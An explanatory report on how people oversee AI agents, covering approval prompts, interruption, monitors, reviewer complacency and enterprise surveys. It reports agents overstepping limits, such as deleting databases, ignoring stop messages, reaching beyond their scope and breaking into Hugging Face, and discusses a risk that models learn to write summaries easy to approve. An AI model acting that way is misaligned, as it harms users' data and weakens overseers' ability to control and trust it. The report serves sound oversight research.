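Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Growth was fastest among people who aren't software developers, who are presumably less likely to recognise a dangerous command. But about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the week studied.

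Inside OpenAI, 28.6% of users had at least five agents running at the same moment at some point that week. The heaviest 1% ran about 71 hours of agent work a day. If one of them did nothing but watch for eight hours, each hour of agent work would get less than seven minutes of attention:

8 / 71 × 60 ≈ 6.8 minutes

OpenAI's staff have unlimited access and know the product unusually well, so other companies may never work this way. But Anthropic's staff are heading in the same direction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Some now build tools to monitor the agents instead, and Anthropic has published a snapshot of how well it oversees agents on its own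 systems in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

In the earlier formula for expected harm, N × k × p × s, the number of agents in use (N) has risen sharply. The number of consequential actions each agent takes without a person's review (k) has very probably risen too, and the average harm of a failure (s) has probably risen as well. For Codex, the fivefold growth in users alone would multiply expected harm by five unless the chance of a mistake (p) fell by four-fifths. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and automatic review stops some of the rest. But none of these usage records measures how often unreviewed actions go wrong, so they can't show whether the improvement has been large enough.

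## Studies of human review and failure detection

Usage records don't show how often someone catches an agent's mistake. That rate determines u, the chance that nobody catches a failure in time, in the earlier inequality B > p × u × L. In the earlier example, an agent deletes customer records while tidying a test folder. The developer could refuse the command when the agent asks for approval, or interrupt the agent partway through. A log or an automated monitor could reveal the deletion afterwards. If all of these fail, a customer may complain that their account has disappeared.

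If each of these four safeguards independently caught half of all failures, only 1 failure in 16 would escape them all. But the first three often depend on the same person, who may be tired or not know what the agent's credential gives access to. And if the records have no backup, only approval and interruption can prevent their loss, so 1 deletion in 4 would succeed even under these generous assumptions.

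### Approval before the action

An approval step works only if the prompt tells the person what the action will do and the person reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run the program setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that program contains.

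In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much improving the prompts helps. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An attacker's note misleads the agent into copying raw invoice rows into report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

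The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to approve or deny. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
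| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. With each display, reviewers made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

Better prompts also take longer to review. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe, a company that replaced the short description with the best display would catch about one more unsafe request for every 325 requests reviewed. Its reviewers would spend roughly 90 more minutes reading those 325 prompts and would wrongly refuse about 19 more legitimate requests. The change is worthwhile if an unsafe request could expose a customer's data, but not for most edits to a draft.

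### What a 93% approval rate means

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic links this rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but careful users could also approve a similar share.

Hossain and colleagues' results show how little the rate reveals. Suppose again that 1 request in 100 is unsafe. Reviewers with the short description would approve

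0.99 × 91.7% + 0.01 × 55.0% ≈ 91.3%

of all requests. If they refused every unsafe request and treated the legitimate ones as before, they would approve 90.8%. Half a percentage point separates reviewers who let through most of the dangerous requests from reviewers who let through none.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic paid a research vendor to do this with 1,053 professional testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

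This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 93% figure, but Anthropic published it to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers were not risking projects of their own. The fall over the session may also be partly because testers who click faster are more likely to reach 50 prompts. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

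Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description. One likely reason for the difference is that reviewing was their only task, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to write software and saw one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones, which is closer to how people use agents.

People outside software also approve a lot of overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve each action spent about eight seconds on each and allowed 40% of the overreach. Twelve of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

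Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would welcome that. A person who approves an extra action has arguably authorised it, so the 40% figure overstates how often people failed to notice something they didn't want.

Another 35 participants began by setting standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18) but approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people will read prompts more carefully if they get fewer of them.

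### Interruption during the action

To interrupt an agent, a person has to be watching, understand what is happening, have enough time and know a stop command that works. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody had time to interrupt it. Summer Yue was watching OpenClaw and understood at once what it was doing to her inbox, but her messages didn't stop it.

Nobody knows how often people manage to stop an agent before it does harm, because usage records show how often people interrupt but not how many harmful actions they miss, and incident collections contain mostly failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before human intervention. That gives people regular chances to step in, although an agent can do a lot of damage in ten steps.

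Continuous watching is a poor substitute for such pauses. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, and concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults without an automatic alarm.

Bainbridge argues that when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules, only whether its decisions look acceptable. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the process. By that standard, a company that lets an agent delete its database with one command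 shouldn't count an employee with a stop button as a safeguard.

Supervision can still help when events move slowly enough. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which human overseers helped agents avoid manipulative websites, though doing so narrowed the overseers' attention and took more mental effort.

### Logs, monitors and checks afterwards

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards lets the reviewer take their time, but it requires an accurate record, a reviewer who knows what to look for, and actions that someone can still undo or contain.

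In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three web tasks at once with an agent. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical fault, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the agent's record listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The agent had produced the record of its own work, so the record repeated its mistake.

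The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The studies are small, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but they give reason not to judge a display by whether its users feel well informed.

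Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, identified more precisely where checking goes wrong. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a defect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions.

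In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error. A participant could catch it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which would produce a balance above zero instead of zero.

In 71 usable attempts at tasks with silent defects, participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%). They did some extra checking in 65 attempts, so laziness wasn't the main problem. But they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts for which they gave a rating.

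More skilled participants fixed more defects, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

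Developers take similar shortcuts outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Relying on tests saves time when they cover what matters, but the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also had a passing check.

Automated monitors can read far more than a person can, but like automated permission checks, they catch only some overreach, and someone has to respond to their alarms. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. A person who investigated every alarm would find about 11 false alarms for each real problem.

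People who get mostly false alarms tend to stop responding. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call this neglect "disuse" and note that designers often cause it by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. A company could reduce false alarms by making its monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more real failures.

### Complaints from people affected

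A complaint can reveal a failure that the company never thought to look for. At PocketOS, people who arrived to collect their cars would have exposed the missing bookings even if nobody had noticed the deletion. But the affected person has to notice the harm, connect it to the company and find someone who will investigate. The affected person doesn't need to know that an agent was involved, but the company has to find that out to fix the cause.

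None of these studies measures how often people complain about harm from agents. The 290 reports about users' files contain only cases that somebody noticed and wrote about, so they can't show what share that was. It is possible to say which failures complaints will tend to miss, though. Suppose an agent sends out wrong invoices and each affected customer has a 5% chance of noticing and complaining. If 100 customers get one, the company is almost certain to hear about it, because the chance of at least one complaint is

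1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

If only three customers get one, the chance is 14%. Customers also have a reason to complain when the agent overcharges them, but may keep quiet when it undercharges them.

Complaints also come too late to protect the first person affected, because people complain after the harm has reached them. They can still limit how long a fault continues and help a company repair the damage.

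### Why good automation gets poor supervision

Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and say it can result in monitoring failures. Much of the research attributes the problem to the job, although the word "misuse" suggests that the user is to blame.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well 40 people caught automation failures in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

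Researchers call this effect automation-induced complacency. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. This is a problem for agents because people usually delegate a task in order to do something else. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said they wanted to do other work while the agent ran and come back to review its work.

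A supervisor's complacency can cancel out much of the benefit of a better agent. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes mistakes in 5% of its actions and its supervisor catches 80% of them, leaving 1% of actions with uncaught mistakes. A new model makes mistakes in only 1% of actions, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20% of them. Uncaught mistakes fall only from 1% to 0.8% of actions, although the new model makes one-fifth as many mistakes. The supervisor has saved some effort, but a company that measured only the agent's error rate would badly overestimate its progress.

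Bainbridge adds that a person who no longer does the work loses the skill to do it over years, yet has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. She suspected that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose skills the next generation wouldn't have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

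### Designs that make oversight harder

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents. They think companies tell users to check an agent's work but design the product in ways that make checking difficult. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each action, following a long plan and reading more text than anyone could absorb. After repeated prompts, they learn to approve without thinking, and they lose some of their ability to judge the work they hand over.

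Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk rather than something they have observed. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent plan will reward fluent plans. The model may then learn to write summaries that are easy to approve, which makes the next reviewer even less attentive. This could happen without anyone intending it.

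Their evidence is strongest on attention, where the experiments with planted errors support them. It is weaker on the loss of skill, where much of it comes from self-reports or from other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often used agents were no worse or better at catching silent defects than people who rarely did. This result does not support the loss of skill or the opposite view that users will adapt with experience. With 36 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

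Mitchell and colleagues respond to the hope that users will adapt to agents by pointing out that people learned to use search engines by judging results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions as it works. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because users already lack the attention needed to read them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

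A third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need much oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this. Their answer is good for irreversible actions but less convincing where mistakes do little harm, because leaving even a mediocre agent unsupervised can be worthwhile there.

Their proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff, and having people regularly do the work without AI. A company can also plant known errors, as Anthropic's vendor did, to test whether its reviewers catch them. Doing so may improve their reviewing too. When Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their own results after three tasks, the share of silent defects the participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But one participant said the results made them suspect a trap, a suspicion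 that might fade at work.

Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep people alert, because they will stop trusting the system. Companies could reduce the loss of trust by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, so that they don't blame the agent for them.

The amount of review a company needs depends on more than the agent's average accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to review about a third more work.

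### When people review less

If human review were the only safeguard against serious failures by agents, a company that cut back on it should soon see such failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer.

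The company roughly met its goal, with pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though He and colleagues attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of changes with no human review rose about ninefold:

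(0.32 × 3.1) / 0.11 ≈ 9

By the same arithmetic, reviewers left written comments on about two-thirds more changes than before, but they still fell further behind.

It isn't clear how common it is for people to review AI-assisted code changes less often than other changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

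At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly despite the thinner review. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of an AI-written change than to open a new feature. These results are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that AI-written code is so bad that a company will quickly suffer if people no longer read all of it. Either most of the code was good enough, or tests and automated reviewers caught the worst of it.

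A revert shows that somebody noticed a fault and chose to undo the whole change. Counting reverts misses faults that developers fix with a further change, and faults that nobody has found yet. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for instance, might not have led to a revert for months. Revert counts also don't measure how much damage a fault did before someone removed it, or whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

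The number of failures can also grow while the share of changes that are reverted stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. If a team used to make 1,000 changes and revert 20, it would now make 1,800 and revert 28. The share falls from 2% to 1.6%, but customers are exposed to eight more bad changes. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

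The result also comes from work that is unusually easy to undo, so it is weak evidence about agents whose mistakes are irreversible.

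## Surveys of organisations that deploy agents

He and colleagues followed a single company. Surveys cover thousands, and can record both what each company's agents may do and how the company checks them, which usage records rarely show together. But respondents can report only what they know and are willing to admit, and many of the companies that pay for these surveys sell remedies for the problems the surveys cover.

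Five surveys from the second half of 2026 bear on whether checks on AI agents keep up with the authority the agents are given. The most detailed is by the accounting and consulting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics. *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026), from the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp, gives a full account of its method. The other four are VentureBeat's, reported in Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026); Vanson Bourne's, in Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026); Splunk's, in Pogorelec's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026); and Dataiku's, in Cawley's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (2026). The table paraphrases the survey questions from these reports.

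| Who ran it | What they sell | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Technology news and market research | 140 readers and panel members, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy agents | Can agents make some production changes on automated checks alone, or will they within a year? | 56% yes, against 75% a month earlier |
| EY and Oxford Economics | Auditing, consulting and economic research | 1,754 senior leaders at large organisations that use agents | Can agents make or approve material business decisions? Do you have monitoring, detection and rollback for most or all agents? | 41% yes to the first, 6% to the second |
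| Vanson Bourne | Survey research for other companies | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Can your team's AI act without routine review or human approval? | 54% to 59% yes, depending on the type of AI |
| Splunk | Software for monitoring computer systems | 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries | Can you measure the quality of your agents' output? | 56% no |
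| Dataiku | Software for building and managing AI | UK companies | Has an agent "gone rogue" and affected your business or customers? | Over half yes |

### Why almost every company reports a problem

In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one problem or near miss in the past 12 months that needed intervention or correction. This sounds damning, but large organisations give their agents a lot of work. If an organisation's agents took only 1,000 actions in a year and 99.5% of them were fine, the chance of at least one problem would be

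1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 99.3%

EY didn't measure how serious the problems were either, so a misfiled document could count the same as a leak of customer data.

According to GameBusiness.jp, 1,204 organisations reported that an agent had taken an incorrect action, and 37% of those said at least one such action had taken effect and needed correcting. That is about 445 organisations, or a quarter of the sample. This is a lot for one year, though some of the corrections may have been trivial.

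A third of organisations (33%) said an agent had reached, or tried to reach, data, tools or systems beyond its intended scope. This is the survey's closest measure of overreach, but it includes blocked attempts and excludes unnoticed ones, so the share whose agents succeeded could be higher or lower.

Other "at least one" questions have the same weakness. Among VentureBeat's respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said an agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. If each company had launched 20 features that passed, and each had a 5% chance of failing in this way, about 64% of companies would have had at least one such failure. The result shows that passing a company's own tests doesn't guarantee that a feature will work, but it is consistent with 95% of the features that pass causing no failure that customers see.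 Dataiku's figure would also rise as companies used more agents, even if each agent became somewhat safer.

### Comparing authority with checks

International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) describes businesses that let agents move money, sign contracts and make hiring decisions. In EY's sample, 21% of organisations let agents initiate financial transactions, 19% let them sign contracts, and 41% use them for a broader group of decisions, such as hiring and procurement. More organisations use agents for internal work, such as summarising documents (83%), and for dealing with customers (60%).

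EY calls its standard for checks an "agentic chain of control". An organisation must first monitor most or all of its agents continuously and be able to produce a log of what each one did, which 26% can do. It must also be able to detect a runaway agent before it causes any financial or operational damage, and 11% meet this condition as well. Finally, it needs a set procedure for stopping and reversing a wrong action. Only 105 organisations, or 6%, meet all these conditions.

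The 41% and 6% figures don't measure the same agents, so comparing them can exaggerate the gap. Suppose a company has 100 agents, of which five handle money and the rest summarise documents. If it has excellent controls on the five and none on the others, it counts towards the 41% but not the 6%, even though its controls are roughly where they need to be.

The figures for financial transactions allow a somewhat better comparison. Agents can initiate them at 39% of the organisations with the full chain and at 20% of the rest, which gives about

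0.39 × 105 ≈ 41 organisations with the full chain

0.20 × 1,649 ≈ 330 organisations without it

So roughly nine in ten of the organisations that let agents start transactions lack the full chain. Some of them may be like the company with 100 agents, but probably not all 330, because many organisations lack even the basic parts. For example, only 65% say they can stop an agent immediately or revoke its access, and 44% say they can stop an agent but can't detect uncontrolled behaviour before it does harm, which limits how useful stopping it is.

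Organisations with better controls also grant agents more authority, which is encouraging because a careful company would put the controls in place first. The survey can't show that these organisations did so, though, and EY warns that the differences are correlations and that successful organisations may simply invest more in controls.

Organisations with the full chain of controls had problems about as often as the others but were better at containing them. Among organisations that had seen an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full chain said they had stopped every one before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. The true gap may be larger, because an organisation with poor detection may believe it stopped every incorrect action when it stopped only the ones it saw.

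None of the 93 healthcare organisations had the full chain. If healthcare matched the average of 6%, the chance of finding none would be about 0.3%. However, EY looked at 17 sectors, and the chance of finding none in at least one of 17 such sectors is about 5%. The result is a reason to look more closely at hospitals' agents, whose mistakes can injure people, but it doesn't establish that healthcare is worse than other sectors.

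Splunk's figures also suggest that checks lag behind use, but for less dangerous work. In its survey, 62% of respondents often rely on agents to work out why a system broke, and 56% can't measure the quality of what agents produce, so at least 18% must be in both groups. But diagnosing a fault doesn't change the system, and an engineer can usually test the diagnosis. About a quarter of respondents never let an agent write new code.

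### Respondents may not know

In EY's survey, 46% of chief executives said their organisation could stop an agent immediately, compared with 67% of other senior executives. Unless the chief executives happened to work at less prepared organisations, at least one group is often wrong. The other executives are probably closer to the systems, but may also be less willing to admit that a control they are responsible for doesn't exist.

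Nobody outside the organisations checked the answers. An executive might sincerely say that the company can stop an agent because it bought software with that feature. Summer Yue would presumably have said that she could stop OpenClaw, before she had to run to her computer to stop it.

In the same survey, 62% of organisations said that most or all of their agents are reviewed by someone who can spot a problem and intervene, but only 23% apply such review consistently to every agent. A reviewer may still miss most of an agent's mistakes, as the experiments with planted errors showed.

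Vanson Bourne's respondents gave similar answers about very different technologies. The share who said their team's AI could act without routine review or approval was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 54% for tools that generate text or code, and 56% for each of the other categories. Those include predictive analytics and robotic process automation. The latter often means fixed-rule software that companies ran unattended long before they had AI agents. The similarity suggests that many managers answered from a general impression of their company's AI. Whatever the reason, the survey provides little evidence of how much authority agents have.

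### Sponsors and loose definitions

A sponsor with something to sell can get an alarming result without falsifying anything, by choosing a question to which almost everyone will say yes. For example, 87% of Vanson Bourne's respondents said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, but few managers would say their controls need no improvement. The same percentage said AI projects need faster authorisation. Pogorelec quotes the chief executive of the technology consultancy Avanade, who warns of a "dangerous gap" between confidence and reality.

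The sponsor's interest is clearer in Splunk's case. Its parent company, Cisco, published the survey, and Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, quotes Cisco's president saying that common data platforms are "the key" to trustworthy agents. Splunk sells such a platform. In a positive finding that got less attention, 86% of respondents said AI had helped them detect problems faster.

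In September, EY (2026) announced that companies were deploying autonomous AI faster than their controls could keep up, but on 8 December, EY (2026) announced that senior leaders put trust and control of data ahead of speed. Both claims may be true, and both are good for EY's business of advising companies on controls. Between these announcements, EY (2026) presented the Oxford Economics survey mainly as evidence that organisations with connected controls report greater savings. To its credit, EY included the caveats about severity and causation that most news headlines left out.

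The wording of the questions is at least as much of a problem as the surveys' sponsorship. In a survey of US leaders, EY (2025) found that only 14% said agentic AI was fully implemented in their organisation. CIO reports that about half the leaders in the same survey said they were currently using it, but adds that they did so "perhaps dubiously", since the term "now encompasses almost everything". A writer could therefore cite this survey as evidence either that agents were rare or that they were widespread.

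Respondents can also hold inconsistent views. In that survey, 89% thought human intervention would always be crucial, yet many expected agents to run large parts of a business. EY's head of AI consulting said the figures "seem to contradict each other".

"Rogue" is even more ambiguous than "agent". Some people would use it for an agent that evades a restriction on purpose, others for a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund. Dataiku's result therefore can't show how often agents overreach, but it suggests that many managers have seen a failure that reached the business or its customers.

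Loose wording also makes it easy to see trends that aren't there. Fortune (2025) reported a July 2025 survey, sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services, in which only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. The difference between that figure and the 41% that now let agents make or approve material decisions doesn't show that trust grew sevenfold in a year, because a company can let an agent approve small purchases without fully trusting it to run procurement. IBTimes UK's *Agentic AI Needs an 'Adult in the Room'* (2026) cites an EY survey in which 78% of leaders said in March that AI adoption had outpaced their ability to manage its risks. To learn whether that problem is growing, researchers would have to ask a similar group the same question later.

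Attitudes and plans can also be mistaken for practice. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 33% of organisations without the full chain were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, while 20% of them let agents start transactions now. VentureBeat's 56% combines practice and plans. Among organisations that deploy agents, 32% already let some agents or changes through without human review, but only specific ones they consider low-risk, and another 24% are building towards this.

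### Could VentureBeat's fall be chance?

VentureBeat asked the same question in July and August, so its survey is the best available evidence of a change. The share of respondents that allowed unreviewed production changes, or planned to within a year, fell by 19 percentage points. The samples were small, so some of the drop could be because the August group happened to contain more cautious people.

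The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in July and August, p is the share in both samples combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents whose organisations deploy agents. Since 16% of August's 140 respondents were at organisations that don't deploy agents, n₂ is about 118. If July's group was the same size, p is 0.655 and

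z = 0.19 / 0.062 ≈ 3.1

Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation for the fall, because a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. The fall would still be statistically significant at the 5% level if July's sample had as few as 33 respondents at organisations that deploy agents.

But the test assumes that both groups are random samples from the same population, and neither is. VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of volunteers each time. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say over buying AI, up from 44% in July. Plumb therefore looks only at those buyers, among whom the share fell even further, from 88% to 61%. So the higher proportion of buyers didn't cause the fall, but the groups could differ in other ways, such as industry or company size.

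The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that August's volunteers included more OpenAI customers. More than a quarter of companies are unlikely to have adopted one supplier's tools in a few weeks. If the mix of respondents had not changed, the fall in trust would also have required about a quarter of the companies that allowed or planned unreviewed changes to drop the idea within a month. Large companies seldom change their release procedures that fast, although they can abandon a plan more quickly.

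The fall is therefore probably not due to chance alone, but some or even most of it may come from differences between the two groups of readers. Similar results in a third and fourth wave would make a real shift much more likely.

### Are companies taking authority back?

Among VentureBeat's respondents that deploy agents, the share who expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. If the change is real, companies are becoming more reluctant to give agents further authority, but they aren't necessarily taking back what they have already granted, because a company that plans to keep human approval may never have given it up.

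Spending plans show little sign of a sudden shift towards keeping people in charge of releases. In July, 31% of respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 30% in August. Companies that had just made that shift might plan to spend more on reviewers, although budgets often change more slowly than opinions.

Other surveys show signs of caution. Among Vanson Bourne's respondents, 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. EY's December announcement describes US leaders who accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to govern autonomous systems. In an IBM survey mentioned by EconoTimes, 75% of respondents reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. The IBM result is more persuasive evidence of caution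 than a list of priorities because delays cost money.

The usage records, by contrast, show a shift towards tools with more power to change things and towards automatic review in place of human approval. Both sources could be right, because the usage records mostly cover developers and the surveys mostly cover executives at large companies. An executive may insist on human approval for production releases while the company's programmers switch to a mode in which nobody approves individual commands.

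These surveys don't show that companies in general have reduced the authority of agents already at work, though a few are known to have done so, such as AWS, which decided to require peer review after the Kiro outage. The surveys do support the claim that many organisations give agents consequential powers without the means to notice and reverse a mistake. To find out whether that is changing, someone would have to ask the same companies each year how many of their agents can make payments or delete data without approval. A national statistical office could do this well because it can draw a random sample of companies and has no financial interest in selling monitoring software.

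## Outside reviews: what was checked before agents were given access

The companies in those surveys described their own controls. Outsiders know somewhat more about the companies that build agents, because some publish safety tests, a few have let investigators in, and California is suing one of them.

### What developers publish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They searched documentation, websites and papers for 45 kinds of information about each agent, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They found documented third-party testing only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

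Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself. Most of the others run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, which its developer may have tested thoroughly. But those tests don't cover the tools and permissions that another company adds. Qu and colleagues found that the same model can overreach far more often in one framework than in another.

Missing information doesn't prove that nobody tested these agents. Staufer and colleagues record "None found" when they found nothing public, and "None" only when they confirmed that something didn't exist. A company might keep its results private to avoid helping attackers, or show them only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. HubSpot, for example, discloses that a security firm tested its agents' defences, but it doesn't publish the methods or results.

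How much we can infer from silence depends on how willing companies are to publish. Suppose half of all developers test their agents properly, 40% of those publish the results, and the rest have nothing to publish. The chance that a silent developer has tested its agent is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

which isn't much below the 50% we started with. If 80% of the developers that test also publish, the chance falls to 17%. Either way, a customer can't base its decision about access on results it hasn't seen.

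### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI is one of the more open developers in the index, but it misjudged what its own agents could reach. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

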